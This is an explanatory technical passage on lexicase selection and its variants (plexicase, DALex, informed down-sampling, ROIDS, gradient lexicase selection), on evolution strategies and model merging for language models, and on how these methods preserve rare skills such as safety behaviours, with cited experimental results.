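A developer might want to know how likely selection is to keep a particular candidate, such as the only model that handles a medical emergency well. Dolson (2023) proved in *Calculating lexicase selection probabilities is NP-Hard* that no fast method can calculate this probability exactly for every table of scores unless many famous hard problems also have fast solutions, which most experts doubt. Even deciding whether the probability is above zero is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy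 to check.

The proof starts from Boolean satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets a list of conditions. Dolson converts any such problem into a table of scores for epsilon-lexicase selection. The order of certain cases represents the true-or-false choices, and one particular candidate can win only if those choices meet every condition. Anyone who could quickly tell whether that candidate can win could therefore solve the original problem quickly. A second conversion extends the result to strict lexicase selection and most variants, including down-sampling.

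An auditor can more easily confirm that a candidate can win than rule it out. A single order of cases in which the candidate wins proves that it can become a parent, and checking that order takes little work. Proving that no such order exists is easy if another candidate dominates the candidate, but otherwise may require a very long search, since even 20 cases have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders.

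Simple counts still put useful limits on a candidate's probability of selection. It is at least the share of cases on which the candidate is the only elite in the whole population, and at most the share on which it is elite, alone or tied. In the earlier table of five candidates, p3 is the only elite on one of the four cases and ties on another, so its probability must lie between 1/4 and 1/2. The exact value is 1/3. For p4, the limits are 0 and 1/4, and its exact probability, which is zero, cannot be determined from the counts alone.

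Dolson also describes a faster exact method for small problems. It discards candidates that cannot win and cases on which all remaining candidates tie, and it calculates the answer directly when only two candidates remain. For larger problems, an auditor can simulate the selection step on saved scores, without rerunning the models. If a candidate wins none of 10,000 simulated picks, the auditor can be 95% confident that its probability of selection is below about 0.03%, though it may not be zero.

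These probabilities apply to only one population. The next generation has new candidates and scores, so an auditor has to repeat the calculation. Developers can also log the order of cases in each pick and the candidates that each case removed. The log would show where a run lost a rare skill, but not how likely that loss was.

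## Cost and noise: the comparison with tournament selection

Lexicase selection takes more computing time than tournament selection. It is also more sensitive to wrong scores, because a single case can decide which candidate becomes a parent. Researchers have developed several versions that are faster or less sensitive to wrong scores. Most of them skip some cases or bring back some averaging, and both changes can weaken the protection of rare cases.

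### The time needed to choose parents

With $N$ candidates and $C$ cases, picking one parent by lexicase selection takes up to $N \times C$ comparisons, so picking $N$ parents takes time proportional to $N^2C$ in the worst case. Tournament selection takes time proportional to $NC$, because it adds up each candidate's scores once and then compares a few totals per pick. For 1,000 candidates and 200 cases, lexicase selection takes up to about 200 million steps, while tournament selection takes about 200,000.

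Real runs are usually much faster than the worst case, because the pool tends to shrink to one candidate after a few cases. The survey by Geiger and colleagues cites a proof that the expected time in very diverse populations is proportional to $N(N+C)$, or about 1.2 million steps in this example. Selection is slowest when many candidates have identical scores, since no case can separate them. Programmers can avoid this by grouping these candidates and letting one member compete for each group, which doesn't change the selection probabilities.

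These figures leave out scoring, which usually takes more computation than selection. Both methods normally need each candidate's result on each case, or 200,000 program runs per generation in this example, and running a program takes much longer than comparing two numbers. The gap is wider for language models. Testing 20 models on 1,000 prompts takes 20,000 responses and 20,000 judge verdicts, while choosing 20 parents from the results takes at most 400,000 comparisons, which a laptop can do in under a second. Selection time is negligible for a developer who also has to train several copies of a network, so the savings that matter for alignment come from scoring fewer cases.

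### Plexicase and DALex

Two methods make the selection step itself faster. Ding, Pantridge and Spector (2023), in *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection*, estimate each candidate's selection probability once and then draw all the parents from that distribution. Their method, *plexicase selection*, has four steps:

1. Discard every candidate that another candidate dominates, and every candidate that has the best score on no case.
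2. For each case, divide a probability of 1 among the candidates with the best score. Each gets a share in proportion to the number of cases on which it has the best score.
3. Average these shares over all cases.
4. Draw the parents at random with the resulting probabilities.

For the earlier example with five candidates and four cases, this gives:

| Candidate | Exact lexicase probability | Plexicase estimate |
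|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.167 | 0.196 |
| p2 | 0.25 | 0.196 |
| p3 | 0.333 | 0.321 |
| p4 | 0 | 0.036 |
| p5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The specialist p5 keeps its full share. The all-rounder p4, which lexicase selection never picks, now gets a small share because the estimate doesn't account for what happens after a tie.

On seven PSB1 exercises with 100 runs each, the success rates of the two methods did not differ significantly, and plexicase selection chose parents up to ten times faster. Plexicase selection also has a setting, $\alpha$, the power to which each probability is raised, which can make the probabilities more equal or less equal. Increasing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2 raised successes on the Median exercise from 61 to 96 but lowered them on Negative to Zero from 85 to 70, so Ding and colleagues found no single best value.

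Ni, Ding and Spector (2024), in *DALex*, return to a weighted average but draw new random weights for every pick. Each case $c$ gets a random number $z_c$ from a normal distribution with mean zero, and its weight is

$$w_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The candidate with the lowest weighted error is selected. If one case draws a random number of 25 and the next highest draws 15, the first has about 22,000 times the weight of the second, so the second hardly matters unless candidates tie on the first. This closely imitates lexicase selection, and a computer can make all the selections at once with a matrix multiplication. The standard deviation of the random numbers, called the *particularity pressure*, controls how close the imitation is. A value of 20 was enough to imitate lexicase selection in experiments, while a value of zero would weight every case equally, which is the same as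 selecting by average.

In their work on DALex, Ni and colleagues argue that the older methods lose information because they average only once, before any selection. Many averages with very different weights can preserve that information, since each favours different candidates. With moderate weights, even an all-rounder can win. In the five-candidate example, if c2 has twice the weight of each of the other three cases, p4 wins with a weighted total error of 8, while its closest rivals have 9.

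### Scoring candidates on fewer cases

*Random down-sampling* scores candidates on a new random subset of the cases in each generation. This reduces the computation used for scoring, which is the larger part of the total. With a 5% sample of 200 cases, each candidate is scored on ten cases, and the same amount of computation is enough for 6,000 generations instead of 300.

However, such samples often miss rare cases. In the earlier example with a thousand cases, only candidate A passes the ten safety cases, and a random 5% sample contains none of them about 60% of the time. In about 47% of generations, the sample includes at least one case that favours B and none that favours A, so A cannot become a parent. One such generation eliminates A unless variation produces it again.

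Boldi, Lalejini and colleagues (2023), in *A Static Analysis of Informed Down-Samples*, measured this kind of loss. They built artificial populations of 1,000 candidates in ten equal groups, each of which passed its own 20 of the 200 cases and failed the rest. They applied 300 rounds of selection without variation, so a group that disappeared could not return. Lexicase selection on all 200 cases kept every group in all 20 repeats. Selection on random samples of 5%, 10% or 20% of the cases lost groups, more slowly with larger samples. The 5% samples lost groups because ten random cases miss all 20 of a given group's cases about a third of the time.

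*Informed down-sampling* chooses cases that separate the candidates in different ways. It runs a small part of the population, typically 1%, on all the cases and records which candidates pass each one. The distance between two cases is the number of these candidates that pass one but not the other. The sample starts with a random case, and the method then repeatedly adds the case that is farthest from its nearest neighbour in the sample. *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* gives an example with five cases and six programs:

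| Case | Programs that pass | Distance from c1 | Distance from c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 2, 4, 5 | 0 | 5 |
| c2 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3 | 4 |
| c3 | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 5 | 0 |
| c4 | 2, 5, 6 | 2 | 5 |
| c5 | 2, 4, 5 | 0 | 5 |

If c1 comes first, c3 comes next because it is farthest from c1. Of the remaining cases, c2 is at distance 3 from its nearest neighbour in the sample, c4 is at distance 2 and c5 is at distance 0, so c2 comes third. The sample leaves out c5, which has the same passes and failures as c1. A safety test set with 200 paraphrases of one request would shrink in the same way if the models treated the paraphrases alike.

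The paper tested the method with PushGP, with 100 runs per exercise and the same budget of program executions for each method. The table shows successes with 5% samples and distances recalculated every ten generations.

| Exercise | Lexicase, all cases | Random samples | Informed samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count Odds | 24 | 25 | 100 |
| Fizz Buzz | 13 | 64 | 94 |
| Fuel Cost | 41 | 72 | 82 |
| Small or Large | 34 | 93 | 69 |

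The Count Odds problem is to count the odd integers in a list. Random sampling allowed the search to run for 20 times as many generations but hardly improved the result, probably because the samples often left out important cases. The informed samples tended to include empty lists and lists with one odd number or none. People had written most of the frequently chosen cases as edge cases, and the method found them without any description of the problem. This is encouraging for safety testing, where people may not know which cases are important.

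On Small or Large, in which a program labels numbers as small or large, the informed samples did worse than random ones. With random samples, 95% of the programs that passed all the training cases also passed the unseen tests, compared with 74% with informed samples. The benefits were also much weaker in G3P, a second system for evolving programs. G3P solved Count Odds 65 times with all cases, 66 with random samples and 62 with informed ones.

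A small population would make the distances less reliable. The experiments checked ten of 1,000 programs, and a developer with 20 language models might be able to check only two or three on the full test set. If the only model that passes a safety case is not among them, that case looks the same as every other case that all the checked models fail. Checking the whole population solves this but removes the saving in evaluations.

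A developer who knows which cases concern safety can include them in every sample, which also gives them more weight. If each sample contained all ten safety cases and 40 random ordinary ones, A's share of the picks would rise from 25% to about 90%.

### Continuous scores and batches

Noise is a problem even when every candidate takes every test. With continuous scores, the first case would decide almost every pick, which is why epsilon-lexicase selection allows a margin $\epsilon_c$ above the lowest error. The usual margin is the median absolute deviation,

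$$\epsilon_c = \mathrm{median}\big(|e_c - \mathrm{median}(e_c)|\big)$$

where $e_c$ is the list of the candidates' errors on case $c$. For example, suppose five candidates have errors of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.90. The median is 0.15, and the distances from it are 0.05, 0.03, 0, 0.15 and 0.75. Their median is 0.05, so the three candidates with errors up to 0.15 go on to the next case. The margin shrinks as the candidates' scores become more alike.

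This makes selection less sensitive to small errors in a judge's continuous scores, but it doesn't help with pass-or-fail verdicts. If more than half the candidates get the same verdict, the median absolute deviation is zero, and the method is as strict as before. If the verdicts split evenly, the margin is 0.5, which is less than the difference between a pass and a fail.

*Batch-lexicase selection* filters candidates on their average over a group of cases, so a single error matters less. Aenugu and Spector (2019) introduced it in *Lexicase Selection in Learning Classifier Systems* for systems that evolve if-then rules, which vote on how to classify an input. They used batches of 100 cases and kept the rules that scored above a threshold on each batch. On one logic problem, a system using batch-lexicase selection was trained on only 2,000 of about a million possible inputs and reached almost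 perfect accuracy on unseen inputs, better than the other methods tested.

The noisiest problem was recognizing digits on a seven-segment display when each segment had a 10% chance of being wrong. Plain lexicase selection gave the worst results of the four methods. Aenugu and Spector attribute this to the narrowness of the rules, most of which described fewer than five examples, so a few cases eliminated nearly all of them. The noise may also have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Batch-lexicase selection did reasonably well, but the best method was an older one that picks rules with probability proportional to their overall fitness. Both lexicase methods doubled the training time.

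Selecting on batches protects rare cases less than selecting on individual cases, because it brings back averaging. With A and B as the only candidates and batches of 100, a batch contains on average one safety case and three of the ordinary cases that only B passes. If the candidate with the better batch average wins, A's share of the picks falls from 25% to roughly 10%. Averaging over all the cases would reduce it to zero.

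### Telling a rare case from a mistake

A dataset may contain *outliers*, cases that depart from the general pattern because of a wrong label or a bad measurement. Informed down-sampling tends to favour them because they separate the candidates in unusual ways. Geiger, Briesch and Sobania (2026) showed this in *ROIDS*, using symbolic regression. When they corrupted 5% of the training points with large random errors, the informed samples included a corrupted point in almost every generation.

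Their remedy, ROIDS, adds a step before calculating distances. It averages the checked candidates' errors on each case and excludes the 5% of cases with the highest averages. All the runs used tournament selection, so the results concern the choice of cases, not lexicase selection itself. The table shows the median squared error on clean test data over 100 runs, so lower is better.

| Problem | Random samples | Informed samples | ROIDS |
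|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman 1 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Friedman 1 with outliers | 8.3 | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| Friedman 2 | 98.9 | 51.3 | 78.7 |
| Friedman 2 with outliers | 209.6 | 994.8 | 261.8 |

ROIDS did significantly better than informed sampling on all five problems with added outliers. It had the lower median error on five of six real datasets, though the difference was significant on only two. On Friedman 2 without outliers, it lost some of the benefit of informed sampling, perhaps because it excluded unusual but correct cases. That difference was not statistically significant.

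ROIDS is based on the assumption that candidates do badly on outliers because outliers don't fit the pattern the candidates have learned. But candidates also do badly on correct cases that require a rare skill. Suppose ROIDS checks only copies of B in the example with a thousand cases. B fails 70 cases, 60 ordinary and ten about safety, and all 70 have the same average error. ROIDS excludes 50 of them, including about seven of the ten safety cases on average.

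The main difficulty in using case-by-case selection with noisy data is that a rare safety case and a mislabelled case can have exactly the same scores, with nearly every candidate failing and one or two passing. A candidate that passes may have a valuable skill, but if the label is wrong, selection favours it for giving the wrong answer. Someone has to look at the case to tell which it is. A developer could use the ROIDS ranking to decide which cases people should check, rather than to exclude cases automatically.

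### A judge that is wrong 2% of the time

Random errors by a judge model create further misleading wins. Suppose a population has one copy of A and 19 copies of B, and a judge gives a wrong pass-or-fail verdict 2% of the time (a rate chosen for illustration), independently for each response.

- *Ten safety cases that only A passes.* On about three of them, the judge wrongly fails A or wrongly passes at least one copy of B. A remains the only candidate with a pass on about seven.
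- *Sixty ordinary cases that every candidate fails.* On about 16 of them, the judge wrongly passes exactly one candidate, which then wins at once if that case comes first.
- *Nine hundred ordinary cases that every candidate passes.* The judge wrongly fails A on about 18 of them, and any of these can eliminate A if it comes up early.

False wins on the ordinary cases therefore outnumber A's real wins on the safety cases by more than two to one. The expected average falls only slightly, from 0.910 to 0.894 for A and from 0.930 to 0.913 for B, so a method that uses the average would still choose B.

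If the judge's errors are independent, taking the majority of three verdicts cuts the error rate from 2% to about 0.12%, and the 60 cases that every candidate fails then produce only one or two false wins. This triples the number of verdicts needed. It also doesn't correct a case that the judge gets wrong every time, and such a case has the same effect as a wrong label.

### Whether tournaments on changing samples do as well

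Down-sampling also helps tournament selection, so lexicase selection may be unnecessary. Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, tested this idea on symbolic regression. They compared tournament selection with epsilon-lexicase selection, using all the cases, random samples or informed samples for each. They ran each setting 30 times, with tournaments of seven formulas and samples of 10% of the cases. Every run evolved a population of 500 formulas for 2,000 generations, so the runs with samples tested formulas on only about a tenth as many cases.

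The comparison covered three artificial problems with different amounts of noise and four real datasets. On two of the artificial problems, tournament selection did significantly worse than epsilon-lexicase selection when both used all the cases, but it did as well at every noise level when both used either kind of sample. Epsilon-lexicase selection was slightly better on the two smaller real datasets, and tournament selection with samples had the lowest median error on the two larger ones. Tournament selection with samples also took about 40% less time than epsilon-lexicase selection with samples.

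Down-sampling gave tournament selection other advantages associated with lexicase selection. The populations became almost as diverse as under epsilon-lexicase selection. The formulas were also much shorter than those from tournaments on all the cases, which were up to four times as long as those from epsilon-lexicase selection. One likely reason is that the averages covered very few cases. On an artificial problem with 70 training cases, tournaments compared formulas on only seven cases, with a different seven each generation. DALex relies on a similar effect, but it changes the weights for every pick rather than once per generation.

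An earlier comparison, *A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP* (Geiger, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2024), was slightly more favourable to lexicase selection. It used 26 regression problems. When every method could run the same number of tests, epsilon-lexicase selection with down-sampling did best. With 24 hours each, tournament selection with informed samples and epsilon-lexicase selection with random samples did best. With an hour or less, methods that use batches did best. Selection speed matters in regression because testing a short formula is quick, so selection takes a noticeable part of the total time. It would matter much less for language models.

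Boldi, Bao and colleagues (2023) found in *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* that lexicase selection keeps its lead over tournament selection on six program synthesis exercises. They ran each method 50 times per exercise, with the same number of program executions and samples of 5%. They used a tournament size of 30, the best of the four they tried.

| Exercise | Tournament: all cases | Tournament: random | Tournament: informed | Lexicase: all cases | Lexicase: random | Lexicase: informed |
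|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count Odds | 1 | 31 | 34 | 11 | 10 | 49 |
| Fizz Buzz | 0 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 32 | 45 |
| Fuel Cost | 0 | 28 | 37 | 22 | 40 | 41 |
| Small or Large | 11 | 37 | 41 | 16 | 42 | 38 |
| Middle Character | 4 | 17 | 10 | 16 | 30 | 26 |
| Scrabble Score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All six (of 300 runs) | 16 | 118 | 129 | 71 | 154 | 201 |

Lexicase selection had the higher total with every kind of sample. Informed samples added 130 successes for lexicase selection and 113 for tournament selection, while random samples added 83 for lexicase selection and 102 for tournament selection. Tournament selection on random samples did better overall than lexicase selection on all the cases, and on Count Odds it even did better than lexicase selection on random samples. A developer can therefore get much of the advantage of case-by-case selection by keeping the average but changing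 the cases that go into it.

The program synthesis results are more relevant to safety than the regression results, because a program succeeds only if it passes every test. The regression studies measured average error on test data, and a formula can have a low average error even if it is badly wrong on one unusual input in a hundred. Equal averages are therefore not evidence that tournaments protect rare cases equally well. Geiger and colleagues limit their conclusion to symbolic regression and note that lexicase selection still seems better for program synthesis.

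Reward training for language models already uses a different sample of prompts for each update, but this doesn't bring the same benefit, because it trains a single model and so has no separate specialists to select. Instead, an update on a batch without safety prompts can undo what the model learned from an earlier batch.

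## Image classifiers trained by gradient descent and lexicase selection

Developers could give gradient training separate specialists to select from by training several copies of a network and choosing between them. Ding and Spector (2023) tried this on image classifiers in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Gradient Lexicase Selection*, which first appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2022. The networks are tiny by current standards. On CIFAR-10, a standard test of recognising everyday objects, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points for six of the seven networks. They did not measure whether the method preserved rare abilities.

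### Why gradient descent needs a single loss

Gradient descent changes all of a network's weights slightly, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. This direction comes from the gradient, which is defined only when the loss is a single number. A thousand test cases have a thousand gradients, which may conflict, but the weights can move in only one direction at each step. Adding the gradients gives the gradient of the total loss, which combines the test cases again. Lexicase selection can't replace the sum because it chooses among existing candidates and gives no direction in which to change the weights.

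Ding and Spector describe a batch of ten images in which a network classifies nine correctly and one incorrectly. The usual loss for an image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Suppose $p$ is 0.8 for each of the nine images and 0.1 for the tenth, so the average loss is 0.43. An update that raises the nine to 0.95 and lowers the tenth to 0.05 reduces the average to 0.35, even though it makes the network worse on the only image it misclassified.

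The loss does push harder on the misclassified image. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct label's score has size $1-p$, where $p is the probability the classifier gives that label. This is 0.9 for the tenth image, which is misclassified, and 0.2 for each of the other nine. But the nine smaller pushes add up to 1.8, so they outweigh the larger one if they push a shared weight the opposite way.

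### Four copies and one survivor

Gradient lexicase selection leaves the gradient step alone and adds a selection step after it. Each round works as follows:

1. Make $p$ copies of the current network. The main experiments used four.
2. Divide the training images at random into $p$ equal parts, and train each copy on a different part by ordinary gradient descent. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of four copies trains on 12,500.
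3. Shuffle all the training images and test the copies on one image at a time, dropping every copy that gives the wrong label, until one copy remains.
4. If all the remaining copies fail an image, pick one of them at random. Do the same if several copies pass every image.
5. Discard the other copies and start the next round from the winner.

Under the standard lexicase rule, an image that every copy fails leaves the pool unchanged. Ding and Spector changed this rule to save time early in training and noticed no effect on final accuracy. The change makes early selection nearly random, because four untrained copies would all fail the first image 66% of the time if they guessed independently among ten labels.

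A more important difference from genetic programming is that each round picks only one parent. A copy with a rare skill disappears as soon as it loses. In the earlier example with a thousand cases, A alone passes 10 cases, B alone passes 30, and both fail 60. With two copies, the probability that A wins is

$$P(A) = \frac{a + f/2}{a + b + f}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of cases that only A or only B passes, and $f$ is the number both fail. This gives A a 40% chance, more than the 25% under the standard rule, because the shared failures lead to random picks. But if the same contest took place in five rounds running, A's line would survive all five only 1% of the time.

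### Results on CIFAR-10

Two control methods used the same procedure but chose the survivor differently. Random selection ignored the scores, and tournament selection used average accuracy. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Ordinary training | Random | Tournament | Lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 92.85 | 92.97 | 93.12 | 93.40 |
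| ResNet18 | 94.82 | 94.99 | 94.90 | 95.35 |
| ResNet50 | 94.63 | 94.75 | 94.77 | 94.98 |
| DenseNet121 | 95.06 | 95.13 | 95.12 | 95.38 |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.37 | 94.02 | 93.91 | 93.97 |
| SENet18 | 94.69 | 95.04 | 95.01 | 95.37 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 92.60 | 92.77 | 92.83 | 93.00 |

On the six networks that improved, lexicase selection beat ordinary training by an average of 0.47 points, and random selection beat it by 0.17. This suggests that about two-thirds of the gain comes from lexicase selection and the rest from other parts of the procedure. Tournament selection, which chooses copies by their average accuracy, did no better on average than random selection.

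MobileNetV2 got worse under all three selection methods, so lexicase selection is probably not the cause. Ding and Spector suspect that this network, which has far fewer weights than the others, was already performing as well as its size allowed.

The differences are small. A lead of 0.3 points is 30 of the 10,000 test images. For ResNet18, lexicase selection's lead over random selection is three times the larger of the two methods' standard deviations across runs. For EfficientNetB0, the lead is about equal to lexicase selection's standard deviation.

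The benefit was less clear on the other two datasets, where the paper compares lexicase selection only with ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object, six networks gained 0.25 to 0.63 points and MobileNetV2 lost 0.30, but for some networks, the results of repeated runs varied by more than the gain. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.20 to a gain of 0.19 and averaged 0.01.

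### Five times the training

Ordinary training made 200 passes through the data. Gradient lexicase selection with four copies ran for 1,000 rounds. Each round trained every copy on a quarter of the data, which takes as much computation as one full pass, so training took five times as much computation in total, and selection added more.

Ding and Spector argue that lexicase selection does better even with equal computation, because random selection used the same amount. But random selection uses three-quarters of that computation to train copies it discards, so in effect it trains one network for 250 passes, 25% more than ordinary training. A single network trained for all 1,000 passes would be a stronger control, as would one that averaged the weights of the four copies instead of discarding three, but the paper tests neither.

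Using more copies did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10. ResNet18 reached 95.50 with two copies, 95.35 with four, 95.27 with six and 95.38 with eight, and VGG16 showed no trend either. The result with two copies is hard to attribute to specialists, because the copy that labels more images correctly always has the better chance of winning, whichever images they are. With two copies, lexicase selection therefore amounts to choosing the more accurate one with some randomness. The winning line also trained for longer with two copies (300 passes) than with eight (225), which may have helped.

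The gain also depended on the optimiser's momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Resetting it every round gave the best results. Without momentum, ResNet18 scored 94.77, slightly below ordinary training.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Ding and Spector suggest that the method could be valuable in safety-critical applications such as autonomous vehicles, but their experiments did not involve safety behaviour. The only performance measure they report is average test accuracy, which could rise by half a point while a network got much worse at one kind of image. CIFAR-10 also has equal numbers of images in its ten classes, so none of them is rare. A more relevant test would make one class rare and compare accuracy on that class under each selection method.

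They examined ResNet18's features on 100 test images and found fewer inactive ones after lexicase selection than after ordinary training. They interpret this as a sign of more diverse representations, which may help explain the higher accuracy. This result doesn't show that the network kept any particular skill.

The main follow-up, *Lexicase Selection at Scale* (Ding, Boldi and colleagues, 2022), was about speed. Selection could require testing the copies on up to 50,000 images per round, one image at a time, but graphics processors work best on large batches. Most of this testing happened late in training, presumably because the copies agreed on nearly every image by then.

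A faster version of the method tends to test hard images first, giving each image a weight of one plus the number of copies of the network that failed it when it last came up. The experiment covered one VGG network on CIFAR-10. Four variants, two of which favoured easy images instead, needed fewer tests and scored between 92.99 and 93.29, compared with 93.34 for the original method. None of the differences was statistically significant.

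The order of the test cases mattered more for evolved programs. On the Last Index of Zero problem, standard lexicase selection succeeded in 20 of 50 runs. Two versions that favoured hard cases succeeded in 21 and 11 runs, and two that favoured easy cases succeeded in 5 and 2. Favouring hard cases would tend to move a safety case that few copies pass earlier in the order, but it would do the same for a mislabelled case.

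### Evolution strategies for language models

Repeating the procedure with a large language model would require a lot of memory and computation. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes, so 20 copies need 280 gigabytes, and training them by gradient descent needs several times more memory. The developer would also have to store each copy's score on each prompt and select several times per round to give rare skills a reasonable chance of surviving.

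Recent research on populations of language models mostly avoids gradients. *Evolution strategies* add random noise to all the weights of a model, score many such perturbed versions, and move the original towards the better ones. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in version $i$ and $R_i$ its reward, the update to the weights $\theta$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad Z_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

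where $N$ is the population size and $\alpha$ the step size. A computer can regenerate the noise from a short random seed, so it doesn't have to store $N$ models.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that 30 perturbed versions were enough to train models with up to eight billion parameters. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. On Countdown, a task in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 points across seven models, compared with 21.4 for GRPO with groups of 30. In a second experiment that rewarded short answers, GRPO with little or no KL penalty sometimes produced nonsense symbols, while evolution strategies did not. Even smaller populations may be enough. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026)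 improved several models with a population of two by not dividing by the standard deviation.

These methods still aggregate over prompts, because each perturbed version contributes one reward. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, come close to what lexicase selection needs. Their method, EGGROLL, uses noise with a simpler structure, which makes very large populations practical. When fine-tuning language models, it builds a table with the score $s_{i,j}$ of each version $i$ on each question $j$, and then computes

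$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{s_{i,j}-\mu_j}{\bar\sigma}$$

where $m$ is the number of questions, $\mu_j$ the average score on question $j$, and $\bar\sigma$ a standard deviation shared by all the questions. Every version loses the same $\mu_j$ on a question and has the same divisor, so the ranking is identical to a ranking by plain average. Lexicase selection could use the same table before this last step, without running any model again.

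### Why one perturbed model is a poor parent

But picking a single winner from that table would probably work badly. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on Sudoku and Countdown with a population of 30. For much of the training, all 30 perturbed versions were worse than the model they came from, yet adding the weighted average of their noise still improved it. Using lexicase selection to make one of the 30 the next parent would have made the model worse.

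They also tried following only the best of the 30 noisy versions, shrinking its noise to the size of a normal update. The model improved, but less than with the averaged update, because nearly all of the random noise is irrelevant to the task and averaging cancels much of it. They estimate that a normal update moves the weights about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. On the same assumptions, the best single version would move them about 41,000.

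Selecting on individual prompts would make the choice even less reliable. Dailey and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable token, so the same weights always gave the same answer, but tiny changes to the weights still made the score jump. The jumps mattered less when they scored the models on more problems. Lexicase selection can let one prompt decide, so its choice might depend largely on such jumps. One untested compromise is to make many lexicase picks from the population and average the winners' noise.

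### Specialists near a trained model

Adding random noise to a model can produce specialists, at least at the level of whole tasks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) took several models and tested 500 perturbed versions of each on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry. The versions that improved most on one task tended to get worse on others, and this pattern was stronger in larger models.

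RandOpt scores thousands of perturbed versions of a model on a task, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote on each answer. With the same amount of training computation, it mostly matched or beat standard training methods, but answering takes 50 times as much computation. A majority vote is a poor way to keep a rare skill, because if only one of the 50 models has it, the other 49 outvote that model.

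Later work casts doubt on how skilled these specialists are. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), researchers selected the 20 best of 300 perturbed versions on grade-school mathematics problems. On average, only a fifth of the 20 beat the original model on new problems. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and added a random bias to the model's output scores. This worked as well as perturbing the weights, or better, on most reasoning tasks, so the gains may come from varied answers, selection and voting. Gan and Isola themselves found that much of the improvement on grade-school mathematics came from putting the answer in the expected format.

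### Merged models that compete for each task

A search has more reliable specialists when it starts from models with different training. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) began with one model trained for mathematics and another trained to shop on a simulated website. Their method, M2N2, repeatedly merges two models from an archive and keeps the result if it outperforms the archive's worst member. It also tends to pair models that do well on different examples.

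M2N2 limits the total reward for each example and divides it among the models that solve that example, as in implicit fitness sharing. It still sums each model's shares, so it is not lexicase selection, but it protects rare successes more explicitly than the other methods in the table.

| Work | Population | Reported scale or cost | How scores on different prompts combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 30 | 500 updates on 200 problems | One reward per model |
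| Sarkar and colleagues | Up to 8,192 responses in parallel | 12 hours on 32 GPUs for a 14-billion-parameter model | Average over questions |
| Dailey and colleagues | 30 | 500 updates on 800 problems | Average over problems |
| Gan and Isola | 2,000 to 5,000 | 3.2 minutes on 200 GH200 chips for 2,000 versions | One score per model, then a vote on answers |
| Abrantes and colleagues | 15 | About 24 hours on four H100 GPUs | Sum of shared rewards |

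The merged model scored 86.8 on shopping, almost as high as the shopping specialist's 88.9. In mathematics it scored 40.2, a little over half the mathematics specialist's 74.2. Even so, its average of 63.5 was well above the 47.6 of the specialist with the higher average. An ordinary genetic algorithm without the shared rewards did worse in mathematics, scoring 32.2.

Abrantes and colleagues already record every model's score on every training example, so a developer could replace the shared rewards with lexicase selection without much extra work. With only 15 models in the archive, the mathematics specialist could still drop out, so the developer would need to keep a separate copy of that model.

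## Changed test conditions, and training for the worst group

A model that does well on a developer's tests may do worse in use, because users never send exactly the prompts that the tests contain. The difference can take three forms:

- *New examples of a familiar kind.* The tests include requests for help with a poison, and a user makes such a request in words that no test used.
- *A different mix of familiar kinds.* Poison requests make up 1% of the tests but 5% of real conversations.
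- *A new kind of situation.* The tests contain only conversations, and the developer then lets the model control laboratory equipment.

A different mix and a new kind of situation are both examples of *distribution shift*, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

The selection rule can affect results on new examples because it may favour candidates that have learned a general skill or candidates that have only memorised the tests. Its influence is most direct when the mix of cases changes. A model's accuracy on any mix is a weighted average of its accuracies on each kind of case, so a rarely needed skill that selection preserved counts for more when the cases that need it become more common. In the earlier example with a thousand cases, 1% concern safety and B has the higher average. If the share of safety cases rose above about 3%, A would have the higher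 average, although neither model had changed.

No test score shows which candidate will cope with a new kind of situation, so a selection rule can help only indirectly, by keeping a skill that happens to be useful there.

### Evolved programs on new inputs

Plenty of evidence shows how lexicase selection performs on new examples of the same kind as the training cases. It did well on the program synthesis benchmarks, which count a run as a success only if its program passes unseen tests. But it sometimes produces programs that fit the training cases and little else.

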